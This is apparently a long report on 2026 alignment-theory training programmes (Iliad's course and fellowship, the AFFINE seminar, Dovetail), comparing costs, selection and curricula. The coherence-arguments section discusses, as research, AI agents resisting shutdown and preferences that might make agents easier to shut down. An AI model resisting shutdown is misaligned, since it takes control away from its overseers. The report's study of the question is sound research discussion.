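LessWrong's *Bounded Rationality* describes the wider topic as a search for accounts of behaviour that is, in some sense, the best a bounded agent can do. Bounded optimality defines "best" precisely. It is also relevant to the agent structure problem that Dovetail's fellows study, since a lookup table of correct actions can't be bounded optimal on a machine too small to store it.

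Defining the best program doesn't give a designer a way to find it. The designer would have to compare a huge number of programs across every environment in E, weighted by how likely each environment is, and this could take far more computation than the program would ever save. Russell and Subramanian therefore also used a weaker standard, which requires only that a program on a machine some fixed number of times faster does as well as the best program on the original machine, at least in sufficiently complex environments. This standard ignores constant factors in speed, as much of computer science does, but a thousandfold slowdown could keep a robot from braking in time.

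### About 35 places

The steady size of the meetings is poor evidence about the size of the field, because the organisers set the 2025 and 2026 figures in advance. Iliad told the student who asked about 2026 that places were limited. With a cap of 35, the meeting would be the same size whether 40 people applied or 400. Iliad probably kept the Pittsburgh meeting small on purpose, since it planned for growth at its Berkeley conference that August and breakout sessions on unfinished proofs don't work well in a crowd.

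The dates are a little more informative. After one meeting in 2023 and apparently none in 2024, the organisers planned two within 12 months, presumably expecting to fill both. That suggests a group large enough to support a yearly meeting, though the same 35 people could do that by coming back each year. The number of applications and the share of first-time attendees would be better measures, but Iliad has published neither. Application numbers would still leave out people who wanted to come in 2025 but couldn't afford the trip to Pittsburgh.

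## Iliad's taught course and research fellowship

Iliad began training researchers in January 2026 through a research residency it set up with PIBBSS. The organisers wanted to help mathematicians who became interested in alignment at a conference start a first project, since they might otherwise never work on it. The residency ran full time from 5 January to 13 February at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workplace for AI safety researchers. Residents had a mentor and a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. The organisers mainly wanted doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Exceptional applicants could take part remotely to keep an academic post.

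The organisers asked each resident for a research proposal. Iliad would help submit it to funders such as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's AI Security Institute, in the hope of funding another 6 to 24 months of work. Iliad announced the residency's successor programmes a week after it ended, too early to know how many proposals had been funded.

The call for applicants listed 35 possible projects, with stars next to the 20 that were more developed. Some of the starred projects had existing teams to join. By a rough count, 11 of the 35 are about agents in the narrow sense, including embedded agency, selection theorems, and rational and irrational preferences. Only two of those 11 had a star, compared with 18 of the other 24. So agent foundations had many open questions but few groups a newcomer could join, as one might expect about a year after MIRI let its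 agent foundations team go.

In *Announcing*, a February 2026 post, Iliad split its residency into a taught course, the Iliad Intensive, and a three-month research programme, the Iliad Fellowship. People who do very well on the course have a route into the Fellowship. The split suits theoretical work because the background takes time to learn. Altair had found that newcomers to Dovetail needed about six weeks to learn it, the full length of Iliad's residency.

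### A month on the Intensive

Iliad describes the Intensive as similar to ARENA, an established course in alignment engineering, but with more mathematics and less coding. Students work from 10am to 6pm, five days a week for four weeks. Excluding lunch and an afternoon break, that is about 6.5 hours of learning a day, or 130 hours in all. Each day has its own module, and the teaching mixes lectures, reading, discussion, mathematical exercises and programming. On the day about reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns from rewards), students in April could either prove that a standard learning method converges on the right answer or program it for a small grid world.

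Each student gets a fixed $5,000 towards travel and housing, along with a desk and weekday lunches and dinners. Iliad doesn't sponsor visas, though it has written letters of invitation for people to show at the border.

Iliad selects mainly for mathematical ability, and also considers research experience, general competence and motivation. In May it said more bluntly that it would choose people by "estimated mathematical strength". Applicants use one short form for all of Iliad's programmes, in which they describe their reasons for applying, their career hopes and the difficult mathematical ideas they have met. For at least one round, Leon Lang, who is responsible for the course's content, expected to hold no interviews. Dovetail, by contrast, had paid its first applicants to write a research proposal and turned away people who weren't interested in agents. Iliad's method is quicker, and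 probably good at finding people who could do the work, but it gives little sign of whether they will want to study agency afterwards.

The bar for admission was fairly low at first. Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants in April. Lang told someone with two calculus courses, one probability course, and self-study in linear algebra and real analysis that this would probably have been enough. Iliad told another reader that a physics degree and some proof-based mathematics would do, and joked that the AI model Claude could fill in the rest.

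Students from the first cohort called the course "life changing" and "a one-of-a-kind course". Iliad picked these comments, so they show that some students loved the course but not how many. Iliad also admitted that the teaching was uneven and that some participants doubted the choice of topics. The preparation explains much of this. According to Iliad, the staff wrote almost all of the first cohort's modules no more than two days before teaching them, and the order of the modules often depended on when teachers were free.

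In May, Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released the notes and exercises in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* so that others could study them alone and suggest improvements. About 20 people had contributed. A commenter who had put the materials on the reading list for Dovetail's newest fellowship reported that people there really liked them. MacDermott tried to write a literature review of agent foundations in 2023 and found it too hard, so these notes fill a gap, even for people who never attend the course.

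### The Fellowship

The first Fellowship cohort ran from June to August 2026 in London, in partnership with PrincInt. Fellows do individual research with a mentor. Iliad described the Fellowship as more selective than the Intensive and meant for people who would typically have, or be working on, a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, though it doesn't require the degree. (Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a doctorate or postdoctoral post as a requirement, but its text is AI-generated.) Fellows in the September cohort get $6,000 a month for travel and housing, or about $18,000 in all.

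The board's listing mentions projects on simplicity, causality, abstractions, computational mechanics and the geometry of neural networks, and help raising 6 to 24 months of further funding. Of these areas, abstractions is the closest to agent foundations. Iliad's announcements don't name the mentors, so an applicant interested in decision theory, for example, couldn't tell from them whether anyone would supervise that work.

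In its August account of the summer cohort, Iliad mentions no results and acknowledges that staff settled what fellows should produce only later in the programme. Iliad has also begun using fellows to teach on the Intensive because it has too few staff. Teaching may help them learn the subject, as writing explainers helped Dovetail's fellows, but it also takes time from research in a three-month programme.

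### Growth during 2026

Iliad planned six Intensives and five Fellowship cohorts for the year:

| Start | Intensive | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| April | 4 weeks, London, about 16 people | None |
| June | 4 weeks, London, about 15 people | 3 months, London |
| August | 3 weeks, Berkeley, about 37 people | None |
| September | 4 weeks, London | 3 months, London |
| October | 4 weeks, Berkeley | 11 weeks, London or San Francisco Bay Area |
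| November | 4 weeks, London | 14 weeks, London or San Francisco Bay Area |
| December | None | 14 weeks, London or San Francisco Bay Area |

Iliad's August post gives a tenfold rise in applicants between April and September, which, starting from 40, means about 400 for the September course. The post's opening claims instead that the number grew tenfold at each iteration since April, but that can't be right, because it would mean 4,000 applicants for the August course and 40,000 for September's. If Iliad admitted as many people in September as it did in August, it took about one in eleven applicants.

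Even this somewhat overstates the growth in interest. A single form covers several courses and fellowships, so one person can count as an applicant to many cohorts with almost no extra effort. Iliad's director of education, who wrote the post, thought the demand came mostly from the course's novelty and from outreach. Still, 400 people is a lot for a course that covers Löb's theorem. Cohort size, which is stronger evidence of interest, stayed flat from April to June and then more than doubled.

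Iliad hopes to run monthly cohorts in both London and the Bay Area in 2027, if it gets the money and the applicants. Two cohorts a month, each the size of August's, would total almost 900 students a year, and their allowances alone would cost about $4.4 million. The allowances for the first three cohorts came to about $340,000, assuming everyone received the full amount. Iliad's announcements don't name the funders. In June, Iliad was hiring for a role that included writing grant applications. By August, about 15 months after it was founded, it had 15 to 20 full-time staff. Its director of education described it as chaotic, with priorities, job descriptions and reporting lines changing rapidly.

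Iliad (2026) said it added three Fellowship cohorts because "Timelines are short" and the sooner people join the field, the better. In September Gietelink Oldenziel, now Iliad's executive director, called it plausible that the world was on track for superintelligence by Christmas if companies kept racing. The December cohort would finish about two months after Christmas. MIRI's leaders also believed time was short, but gave that as their reason for ending their agent foundations work. The two organisations disagree about whether new researchers can still contribute in the time left.

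In June, Iliad advertised for a chief technology officer to run its "research automation infrastructure", including a project called the Textbook from the Future, and for a software engineer to build the tools. It also wanted a curriculum developer to write for both the course and the textbook. If software can do much of the research, a small group might achieve more in a year than it could by training people alone. But it will still need people who can judge whether a formal result is useful for safety, and a course is a reasonable way to train them.

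### The curriculum

Iliad published 19 taught modules, one for each day, in five clusters: alignment, learning, representations and interpretability, agency, and safety guarantees and their limits. One module is titled Agent Foundations, and three others, on idealised agency, world models and abstractions, are close to it. These four make up about a fifth of the modules, the same as the rough estimate of the field's share of the 2024 ILIAD conference. The field's share of Iliad's activities has therefore stayed about the same, but far more people now encounter it.

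The learning cluster is the largest, with five days, including one on singular learning theory. Computational mechanics, in another cluster, also gets a full day. The Agent Foundations module covers coherence arguments, self-modification, tiling agents, logical induction, two decision theories and the thermodynamics of optimisation in 6.5 hours, or about an hour each.

Self-modification is a good example of how demanding this is for students. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same rules of proof, the agent has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem, the result that made Demski and Garrabrant's agent take the five dollars, an agent that could prove, for every sentence, that a proof of the sentence implies the sentence could also prove every sentence, including the false ones.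 A consistent agent therefore can't fully trust a successor that reasons as it does, a problem researchers call the Löbian obstacle. Students have about an hour to understand it before they move on to the proposed ways around it.

The day on idealised agency is less crowded. In the half on AIXI, students prove that its predictions converge to the truth "on-policy", meaning for the actions it actually takes. An agent that starts out convinced that a certain door leads to disaster will never open it, so it can be wrong about the door forever while predicting everything else perfectly. The other half, on preferences, covers the conditions under which an agent's choices amount to maximising a utility function, and what happens without each condition.

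### Natural latents

The module on abstractions starts from the problem that people care about things like forests and friends, while an AI system might describe the world in quite different terms. To give it human values, its designers need some match between its concepts and ours. The theory of natural latents, which Wentworth helped develop, gives conditions under which a match must exist.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and let Λ be a hidden variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

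- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, a bag contains two types of coin in equal numbers. One type lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent. Somebody draws a coin, and two people each toss it 100 times. X₁ and X₂ are their records, and Λ is the coin's type. If the first person's first toss is heads, the chance that the second person's is heads rises from 50 to 68 per cent, because the coin is probably the first type. For someone who already knows the type, the first toss doesn't change that chance, so mediation holds. Either person can identify the type by checking whether most of their tosses were heads, and would be wrong less than once in a billion times, so redundancy very nearly holds too.

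Other variables fail either mediation or redundancy. The list of all 200 tosses mediates, but neither person can reconstruct the other's half. A constant is trivially redundant, but it leaves the two records correlated. Mediation requires Λ to contain everything the parts have in common, and redundancy prevents it from containing anything else.

The main theorem is that if one agent's variable Λ satisfies mediation and another agent's variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Redundancy makes Λ′ a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given Λ, so Λ′ must be independent of itself given Λ. Only a constant is independent of itself, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, and the agents have the same concept under different names.

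The theorem still holds, with small errors, when its conditions are only approximately met. Given Λ, the uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the sum of three quantities: the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, the uncertainty about Λ′ given X₁ alone, and the uncertainty about Λ′ given X₂ alone. If each person tosses the coin only ten times, each record leaves an average of 0.065 bits of uncertainty about the coin's type, compared with one bit at the start. Any other variable that mediates perfectly then leaves at most 0.13 bits of uncertainty about the type, so an agent that has such a variable almost certainly knows which coin it is.

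This result is attractive because it applies to any agent, including one with a strange design. But both agents must assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ and divide the world into the same parts. A natural latent may also not exist. If the bag held coins of a thousand slightly different types, neither person could identify the type from 100 tosses, and the theorem would guarantee very little.

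It is an open question whether the concepts people care about most are natural latents. "Oak" is a promising case because almost any leaf identifies the species. It is harder to say what the parts of "dignity" would be. An AI system could share a concept with us without caring about it. The module also covers condensation, Eisenstat's related theory of how a whole world model divides into concepts. Iliad presents the two theories together as grounds for hope that agents share the concepts on which human values depend.

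### The dispute over coherence arguments

The Agent Foundations module also covers coherence arguments, which aim to show that capable agents will behave as if they maximise a utility function. These arguments typically begin with an agent whose preferences are cyclic. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes an academic who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The academic holds A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

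Iliad's course materials concluded that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if its preferences are consistent and a utility function can represent them. One commenter, almost certainly the philosopher Elliott Thornley, was surprised to see this and that the materials didn't mention his own post on the subject. *There are no coherence theorems*, which Thornley posted under his forum name, EJT, had argued that no theorem supports this conclusion.

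The most often cited result, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, shows that an agent's choices can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Independence and continuity govern how it treats gambles. The theorem is not about exploitation. The complete class theorem, also in Iliad's module, does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

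The circular example shows at most that an agent should avoid circles. An agent can do that and still have no preference between some pairs of options. EJT contrasts this with indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one gains an extra dollar. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with an extra dollar. EJT calls this a preferential gap. It violates completeness, so no utility function can represent the person's preferences.

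There is a money pump for gaps as well. Suppose the agent can take the egg or move on to a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may move on. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it may then take the latter, and end up a dollar worse off than if it had taken the egg at the start. But it doesn't have to choose this way. EJT's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having refused the egg, it takes the album, which it likes no less than the egg minus a dollar.

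EJT also showed that this policy never makes an agent act against its own preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the later choices. The agent moves on only if at least one of the later options is no worse than the egg. Suppose the policy ruled out an option B and left only C, which the agent likes less than B. B must be worse than the egg, or the policy would have allowed it. By transitivity, C is worse than the egg too, so every later option is worse than the egg, and the agent would never have moved on.

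The need for foresight is the weakest part of this argument, since real agents rarely know what they will be offered next. An agent without foresight could turn down the egg and then find only worse things. But so could an expected utility maximiser that predicted the future badly, so such a loss doesn't show that the agent's preferences were at fault.

In a later summary, Thornley responded to the objection that the mistake is harmless because the complete class theorem does work for agents with complete and transitive preferences. He pointed out that completeness and transitivity are much of what coherence arguments are supposed to establish. He also accepted that AI systems trained in the usual way might still maximise expected utility for reasons unrelated to these theorems.

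Thornley is right about the theorems, and Iliad's wording was too strong. The mistake has some practical importance because he thinks agents with incomplete preferences might be easier to shut down. An agent with no preference between running for a short time and a long time would have little reason to resist shutdown. He suspects researchers overlooked this idea because they believed such agents would be exploitable. Students who learned only the sentence in Iliad's materials could easily dismiss the idea for the same reason, although the module on idealised agency teaches what follows from dropping each axiom.

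One person who replied to the comment agreed that Thornley's point was true and important, but thought that people find coherence arguments convincing for a different reason. They argued that people already measure success in many real tasks on a complete scale, such as profit or the expected good a charity does per dollar, so training on those tasks could produce agents with complete preferences regardless of the theorems. The same person asked Thornley for concrete examples of agents that do well at such tasks and still let people shut them down.

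## The AFFINE seminar in the Czech Republic

From 28 April to 28 May 2026, thirty people studied alignment theory at Hostačov, a chateau in the Czech countryside. The seminar was about as long as an Iliad Intensive, but it had no set module for each day. Participants picked topics from a list, read and argued about them, and taught them to one another. AFFINE ran the seminar, and is almost certainly the network that had raised relatively little money for former MIRI researchers in 2024. Its creator, Mateusz Bagiński, studied cognitive science and worked as a programmer before becoming a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, with the former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen as his mentor.

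### The case against short programmes

The organisers gave their reasons for running the seminar in *AFFINE a retrospective*, posted about a month after it. They think alignment is pre-paradigmatic in a strong sense, because people's concepts of mind, values and purpose are too poor for anyone to state the core problems satisfactorily. Funders and colleagues reward results that outsiders can recognise, and most training programmes require such results within months. A newcomer can reliably meet that deadline only by accepting an existing framework early and solving a problem inside it. The organisers conclude that some people who could have done foundational work end up working on easier, less important questions, often about controlling weak or moderately capable systems, and that new formalisms appear far too slowly.

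*AIAF Fellowship 2026* advertises roughly the kind of programme they have in mind. The AI Alignment Foundation and the company AE Studio pay fellows $12,000 for eight weeks of full-time research. AE Studio's alignment team sets the direction, and each team of fellows works towards a LessWrong post, with a paper if the research supports it. These terms are reasonable for someone with machine learning experience, but a fellow who spent the eight weeks questioning the direction would have little to post. Dovetail's first fellows chose their own open-ended questions and had no papers after three months, as AFFINE's argument would predict.

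The complaint is an instance of Goodhart's law, the subject of a remote talk that Abram Demski gave at the seminar. The law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people select by it. In the simplest case, the measure is true quality plus luck. If the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a project that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in quality, and the other point is luck. A funder who allows for this can still choose well. The problem is worse if applicants design projects to score highly on the measure, which AFFINE's organisers think has happened in alignment research.

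Funders may not be the only reason people avoid foundational questions. Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach people alignment research, commented on the seminar's funding proposal, AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). In Mayer's experience, students either get distracted by a tractable problem that doesn't matter or turn to reading and learning more mathematics. Linear algebra may be hard, but the student always knows what to do next. Mayer's account mentions no grants or deadlines. If it is right, people also avoid these questions because they are uncomfortable to work on, and removing the pressure to publish will help less than the organisers hope.

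Pressure for visible results also does some good, because papers and public posts invite criticism from strangers. Benson-Tilsen, who supported the seminar, pointed out that researchers get no outside feedback on the strong minds they theorise about and have to create that feedback themselves. Benson-Tilsen therefore wanted the organisers to favour people who actively look for flaws in their own ideas. A seminar that discourages papers and posts has to provide such criticism in conversation.

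### Machines and well-specified problems

The organisers' other argument is about which research skills will keep their value as AI improves. AI systems are easiest to train where there is a clear way to check their answers, as in programming and technical mathematics, so the organisers expect AI to improve fastest at research within an accepted framework. They quote Demski, who felt that the Anthropic model Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" in research. They also expect that, by default, people will hand the alignment of superintelligence to weaker AI systems. People would then have to evaluate work they could not have done themselves, produced by systems much better at answering well-defined questions than at finding the right ones. The organisers think progress would depend on the people who "actually get the problem".

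AI's run of mathematical results later in 2026 fits the first part of this argument. The second part is harder to judge, though at least one leading AI company partly agrees with it. In an advertisement for paid residencies for established technical leaders, Anthropic (2026) wrote that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing increasingly matter most in AI research. But this differs from teaching newcomers to find the right questions, because Anthropic was looking for these abilities in professors, founders and senior engineers. It offered them the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and planned to have them work on problems that its own researchers had outlined.

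The argument for training people to frame problems also depends on machines remaining poor at it for longer than people take to learn it. Benson-Tilsen thought that learning to approach the real problem probably takes several years, and guessed that alignment is too hard for humans to solve any time soon.

### The plan and the month

The organisers changed a good deal between the funding proposal and the seminar:

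| | In the proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 35 | 30 |
| Timetable | Four phases: mixing, forming groups, deep work, presentations | Talks and workshops on four days a week, an unconference on two |
| Working together | Stable pods of three to five people from the second week | Peer teaching, arranged through an app |
| Results | Structured showcases of what people had learned | An instruction, halfway through, to stop chasing visible output |
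| Afterwards | 11 more months for about ten people | No sign of a fellowship by December 2026 |

Before the seminar began, Linda Linsefors, who has run AI Safety Camp, endorsed the project after a call with one of the organisers, who goes by plex. Linsefors was less excited after reading the written proposal, because it included stable pods, which had not been part of the plan they discussed. Both preferred flexible groups. plex argued that fixed groups help people doing original work on one project, but that AFFINE's participants would mostly be learning existing ideas and would have more people to teach if they kept mixing.

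The app collected reading material and let participants mark the topics they were willing to explain, so that others could book sessions with them. The organisers believed that good mentors are scarce, that having to teach an idea makes people rethink it, and that following a single mentor discourages initiative. Mentors were not especially scarce at Hostačov, however. The organisers later thanked 19, including Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, although some visited only briefly or spoke remotely. *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, the call for applications, had named 12 mentors, but only five of them were among the 19. Thornley, the critic of coherence arguments, was named in the call but not thanked later.

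Many of the topics came from agent foundations, including embedded agency and problems with expected utility theory. Another was the quantilizer, a proposed defence against Goodhart's law. A quantilizer scores the plans that an ordinary person might choose and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 per cent, rather than taking the plan with the highest score. If one in a million of the person's plans would be disastrous, the chance of picking one is at most one in 10,000, even if a badly designed score puts every disastrous plan in the top 1 per cent. The drawback is that a quantilizer can hardly ever choose a plan that no person would have thought of.

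Participants didn't believe the organisers' assurance that nobody would judge them on output, so they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and deliver it. One participant described a compulsory session halfway through the month, at which the organisers told everyone to stop because they were focusing far too much on visible results. The organisers say that stating the goal openly finally worked. They wanted ambitious theory, not empirical work, on problems that nobody could get far with in a month. Benson-Tilsen had already warned that the planned showcases could make people feel that they had to "publish or perish", and suggested giving full credit for presenting a basic question, the attempts to answer it, and why the obvious answers fail. That might have worked better than an instruction, since it gives ambitious people something to aim for.

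Some participants worked, or hoped to work, in governance or public communication rather than research, aiming to give researchers more time. The organisers first saw this as a bug in a theory seminar. They changed their minds, partly because these participants said AFFINE had been much more useful than governance events, and they now want such people at every seminar. Their first reaction is a little surprising, because one of the three goals in their proposal was to have more people who could explain the problem to governments productively.

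The proposal's selection criteria had also been contentious. AFFINE wanted highly skilled people who were decent team players and would care about saving the world if they thought human extinction was likely. Richard Ngo thought that preferring team players could exclude some of the most interesting candidates, and that people motivated mainly by altruism tend to be worse at open-ended theory. He wanted participants to leave with a sense of why alignment is interesting, arguing that believing a problem is extremely difficult rarely gives people good ideas. plex agreed that curiosity mattered and intended to keep disagreeable truth-seekers, but would not drop the criterion about saving the world, arguing that a seminar needs nearly everyone to take the danger seriously.

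In the call, the organisers required no knowledge of AI safety and said they cared more about truth-seeking and fast learning than about expertise. When they extended the deadline by two weeks, to 22 March, one rejected applicant inferred that too few good people had applied. By mid-April there were enough applications for the organisers to add an online wing. In *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, Bagiński and Roberts invited people anywhere to follow the main talks and discuss them online for about 5 to 10 hours a week. Remote participants could talk to the mentors but could not have mentored projects. People at the chateau expected eight-hour weekdays, so remote participants would spend at most about a quarter as much time on the seminar. The organisers have not published the number of applicants or any results for the online wing,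 so its popularity is hard to gauge.

### Mayer's objection and Bagiński's reply

Mayer's main criticism was that the organisers had no model of how to make people good at alignment research. The proposal promised "deep technical engagement", which Mayer took to mean studying the literature. But Mayer argued that since nobody has a good model of the alignment problem, a researcher mostly needs other skills, such as noticing confusion and persisting when there is no obvious next step. Mayer expected the organisers not to try to teach these skills, because they couldn't say what the skills were. The only person Mayer knew who had seriously tried to teach them on any scale was John Wentworth, at MATS, and he seemed to have covered only a fraction of them. Mayer still thought the project was worth doing.

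Bagiński agreed that it is difficult to stay focused on the real problem, but denied that the organisers had overlooked this. He said that during the seminar and the first two months of the fellowship, people would concentrate on understanding the problem and what others had tried, so that they could recognise lines of thought that predictably fail. Those who grasped the key points fastest would be the most promising candidates for learning research skills in the rest of the year. The organisers would work hard to teach those skills, though Bagiński did not expect most people to acquire them. He added that even a partial understanding would improve public discussion and policy and save people wasted effort.

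This is a fair defence of the whole programme, but it leaves most of the research training to a fellowship that seems never to have started. It also assumes that reading prepares people for original work. Mayer doubted this, and had described reading as one of the ways people escape original work. Bagiński could reply that nobody can tell a new idea from an old failure without knowing the old failures. The dispute is about how much reading to do relative to original work, and a month-long seminar with no follow-up could not settle it.

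The organisers have since moved towards Mayer's position. Mayer became one of the seminar's mentors. For the next seminar, the organisers want workshops on research skills such as "builder-breaker", in which one person proposes a solution and another looks for a case where it fails. They also want the app to match people by the ideas they hold instead of the articles they have read. In a grant application after the seminar, AFFINE said its next steps included studying Wentworth's MATS programme and testing workshops on volunteers.

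### What participants thought of it

Participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 when the organisers asked how strongly they would recommend AFFINE. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, on their mental state at 8.1 and on their long-term productivity at 8. A month after the seminar, they were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people from it and had followed through on most of the plans they made there.

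These are good scores, but the organisers have not said how many people answered. Participants were also likely to be generous after a free month in a chateau with people they liked, and a month gave them little time to notice any long-term effect on their productivity. The score of 8.6 shows that many people came away with a different view of the problem, but they can't easily tell whether the new view is more accurate. The 7.3 contacts figure is the most useful, because it concerns something people did, and lasting contacts were one of the organisers' aims.

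The organisers distrust the numbers too. They wrote that numbers don't matter and that people who stare at them for long enough "reward-hack" themselves, meaning they chase a score instead of what it is supposed to measure. They added that their own numbers were really good. They would rather judge the seminar by how freely participants learned to think, which they admit they can't measure. As evidence, they pointed to the many whiteboards that people filled in the common rooms when they might have been writing or reading papers. But Goodhart's law applies here as well, because a participant who knows that the organisers admire full whiteboards can easily fill one.

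### Money and the next seminar

The organisers sought funding on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money in public. They needed $179,520 for the seminar, or about $6,000 for each of the thirty people who came. They asked for $1,616,120 to fund both the seminar and an ideal year-long fellowship. The 11 months after the seminar would have cost about $1.44 million, or roughly $144,000 for each of ten fellows.

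They also estimated that the seminar alone would provide 44 per cent of the project's full value, that a minimal fellowship at about $240,000 would bring the total to 70 per cent, and that the rest would require the full budget. One commenter asked how the first $60,000 for a fellowship could be worth nearly as much as the following $1.4 million. plex replied that it would support perhaps three to seven people, on very small stipends, at a residential centre for AI safety researchers in Blackpool, but conceded that the estimate was probably too optimistic about such a tight budget. Benson-Tilsen urged donors to fund at least this version, because the foundations people laid in a month might go to waste without longer support.

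On 16 February 2026 the organisers announced that an unnamed private funder had covered the seminar, so they could offer free food and accommodation and some help with travel. They were still applying for money for stipends. The fellowship seems not to have found a funder. Its proposal page still carried the appeal for funding in November 2026, and after the seminar the organisers wrote that they would like to start a longer fellowship. By early December AFFINE's Manifund account had received only one donation, $10,000 around July for preparing future events. The organisers had asked for this money to pay Bagiński and two colleagues, Julia Persson and Noa "Ouro" Hölzer, the minimum wage for two months.

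This fits the organisers' complaint about incentives, since a funder paid for a month with a definite end but nobody has yet paid for a year of open-ended thinking. Donors might have been cautious about a new organisation that warned them it would very likely produce no clearly promising research, though caution explains the missing $1.4 million better than the missing $60,000. The organisers had expected money for AI safety to become abundant by early 2027 at the latest, but they have not reported any sign of it so far.

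In their retrospective, the organizers hoped to hold a second seminar as early as the end of 2026, and in their later grant application they gave the date as January. They appear to have published no call for applications by early December. They opened applications for the first seminar about ten weeks before it began, and on that timetable even a seminar starting on 31 January would have needed a call by about 21 November. For the second seminar, they want a clearer mission, a curriculum that opens with the hardest problems, a mentor for each participant and fewer scheduled sessions. They were also discussing a collaboration with PIBBSS.

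## How the programmes compare in cost, selection and results

AFFINE's organisers told their participants to stop chasing visible results, while Dovetail pays its fellows a wage and expects a write-up from each of them. No single scale fits both, but most of the practical terms can sit side by side:

| | Dovetail fellowship | ILIAD conferences | Carnegie Mellon conferences | Iliad Intensive and Fellowship | AFFINE seminar |
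|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks to 3 months, with extensions for some | 5 to 7 days | 5 days | 3 to 4 weeks; 11 to 14 weeks | 1 month |
| Size | 4, then at least 7 | About 120 in 2024 | 30 to 40 places | 15 to 37 on each course | 30 |
| Place | Online | Berkeley | Pittsburgh | London and the Bay Area | Hostačov, Czech Republic |
| Pay | $25 an hour in 2024; £36,000 a year, pro rata, in 2025 | Free entry, some travel help | Free entry and meals | $5,000 in all; $6,000 a month | Free food and lodging, some travel help |
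| Funder | LTFF, then ARIA | Not named | Not named | Not named | An unnamed private donor |
| Main direction | Selection theorems | Theoretical alignment, about a fifth of it agent foundations | Decision theory, logical induction, abstraction | Mathematics for alignment, about a fifth of it agent foundations | The core problems of aligning superintelligence |
| Published results | Two papers, explainers and posts | Proceedings for 2024 and 2025 | None of their own | Course notes | None, on purpose |

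### Cost per person

Dovetail's first four fellows had earned about $6,000 each by mid-February 2025. AFFINE's budget of $179,520 comes to almost the same for each of its 30 participants. Spread over the hours people put in, the costs still look alike:

| | Cost per person | Hours | Cost per hour | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, first cohort | $6,000 | 240 | $25 | Wages |
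| Iliad Intensive | $5,000 | 130 | $38 | Travel and housing |
| Iliad Fellowship, September 2026 | $18,000 | 520 | $35 | Travel and housing |
| AFFINE seminar | $5,984 | 184 | $33 | Lodging, food and staff |

(The hours assume 40-hour weeks for the Iliad Fellowship and eight-hour weekdays for AFFINE.)

The similarity is mostly a coincidence, because the figures cover different things. Dovetail's fellows paid rent out of the $25, while AFFINE's participants received free lodging and meals but no wages. Iliad's allowances don't cover the cost of its teachers, desks and meals. By August Iliad had 15 to 20 full-time staff, about as many people as it had taught in June, so a place probably costs far more than the allowance. AFFINE's figure is a budget and may differ from what the organisers spent, and Dovetail's excludes Altair's time.

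The full cost of a Dovetail place under ARIA is clearly higher. If the grant was the £299,760 award that fits it best, and the 2026 cohort had the planned four to six fellows, the grant comes to about £23,000 to £27,000 per fellow. Ten full-time weeks at the 2025 salary came to about £6,900, and the rest has to pay for extensions and the two leaders, among other things.

Iliad's calls for the ILIAD and Carnegie Mellon conferences do not include budgets, but the time participants spent can be compared. If all 120 people at the first ILIAD stayed for seven days, they spent a total of 840 days there, fewer than the 930 that AFFINE's 30 participants spent at Hostačov. Attendance figures alone therefore overstate the size of the conferences relative to AFFINE.

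None of these sums is large compared with the funding of one established, related programme. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants, totalling $1,686,290, for a summer fellowship in which academics study parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. AFFINE had asked for slightly less, $1,616,120, to run its seminar and then support about ten people for a year. PIBBSS had a track record, and the same funders had supported it in 2023. Philanthropists will therefore pay enough for this kind of research to cover a year of open-ended theory, and AFFINE's newness probably counted against it more than its price.

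### Selection

Dovetail accepted 3 of its first 14 applicants, or 21 per cent. With so few applicants, one more acceptance would have raised the rate to 29 per cent. Funding partly limited Dovetail's intake, since Altair wished he had more money to offer such good applicants. Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants, or 40 per cent, for its first Intensive, and by September its acceptance rate may have been about 9 per cent.

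A low acceptance rate means little when applying is easy. Iliad (2026) estimated that applying for any or all of its fellowships takes about ten minutes. Dovetail's 2025 interviews and paid proposal took roughly 8 to 12 hours in total. Few people would do that without serious interest, so Dovetail's 14 applicants may have included as many serious candidates as a much longer list at Iliad.

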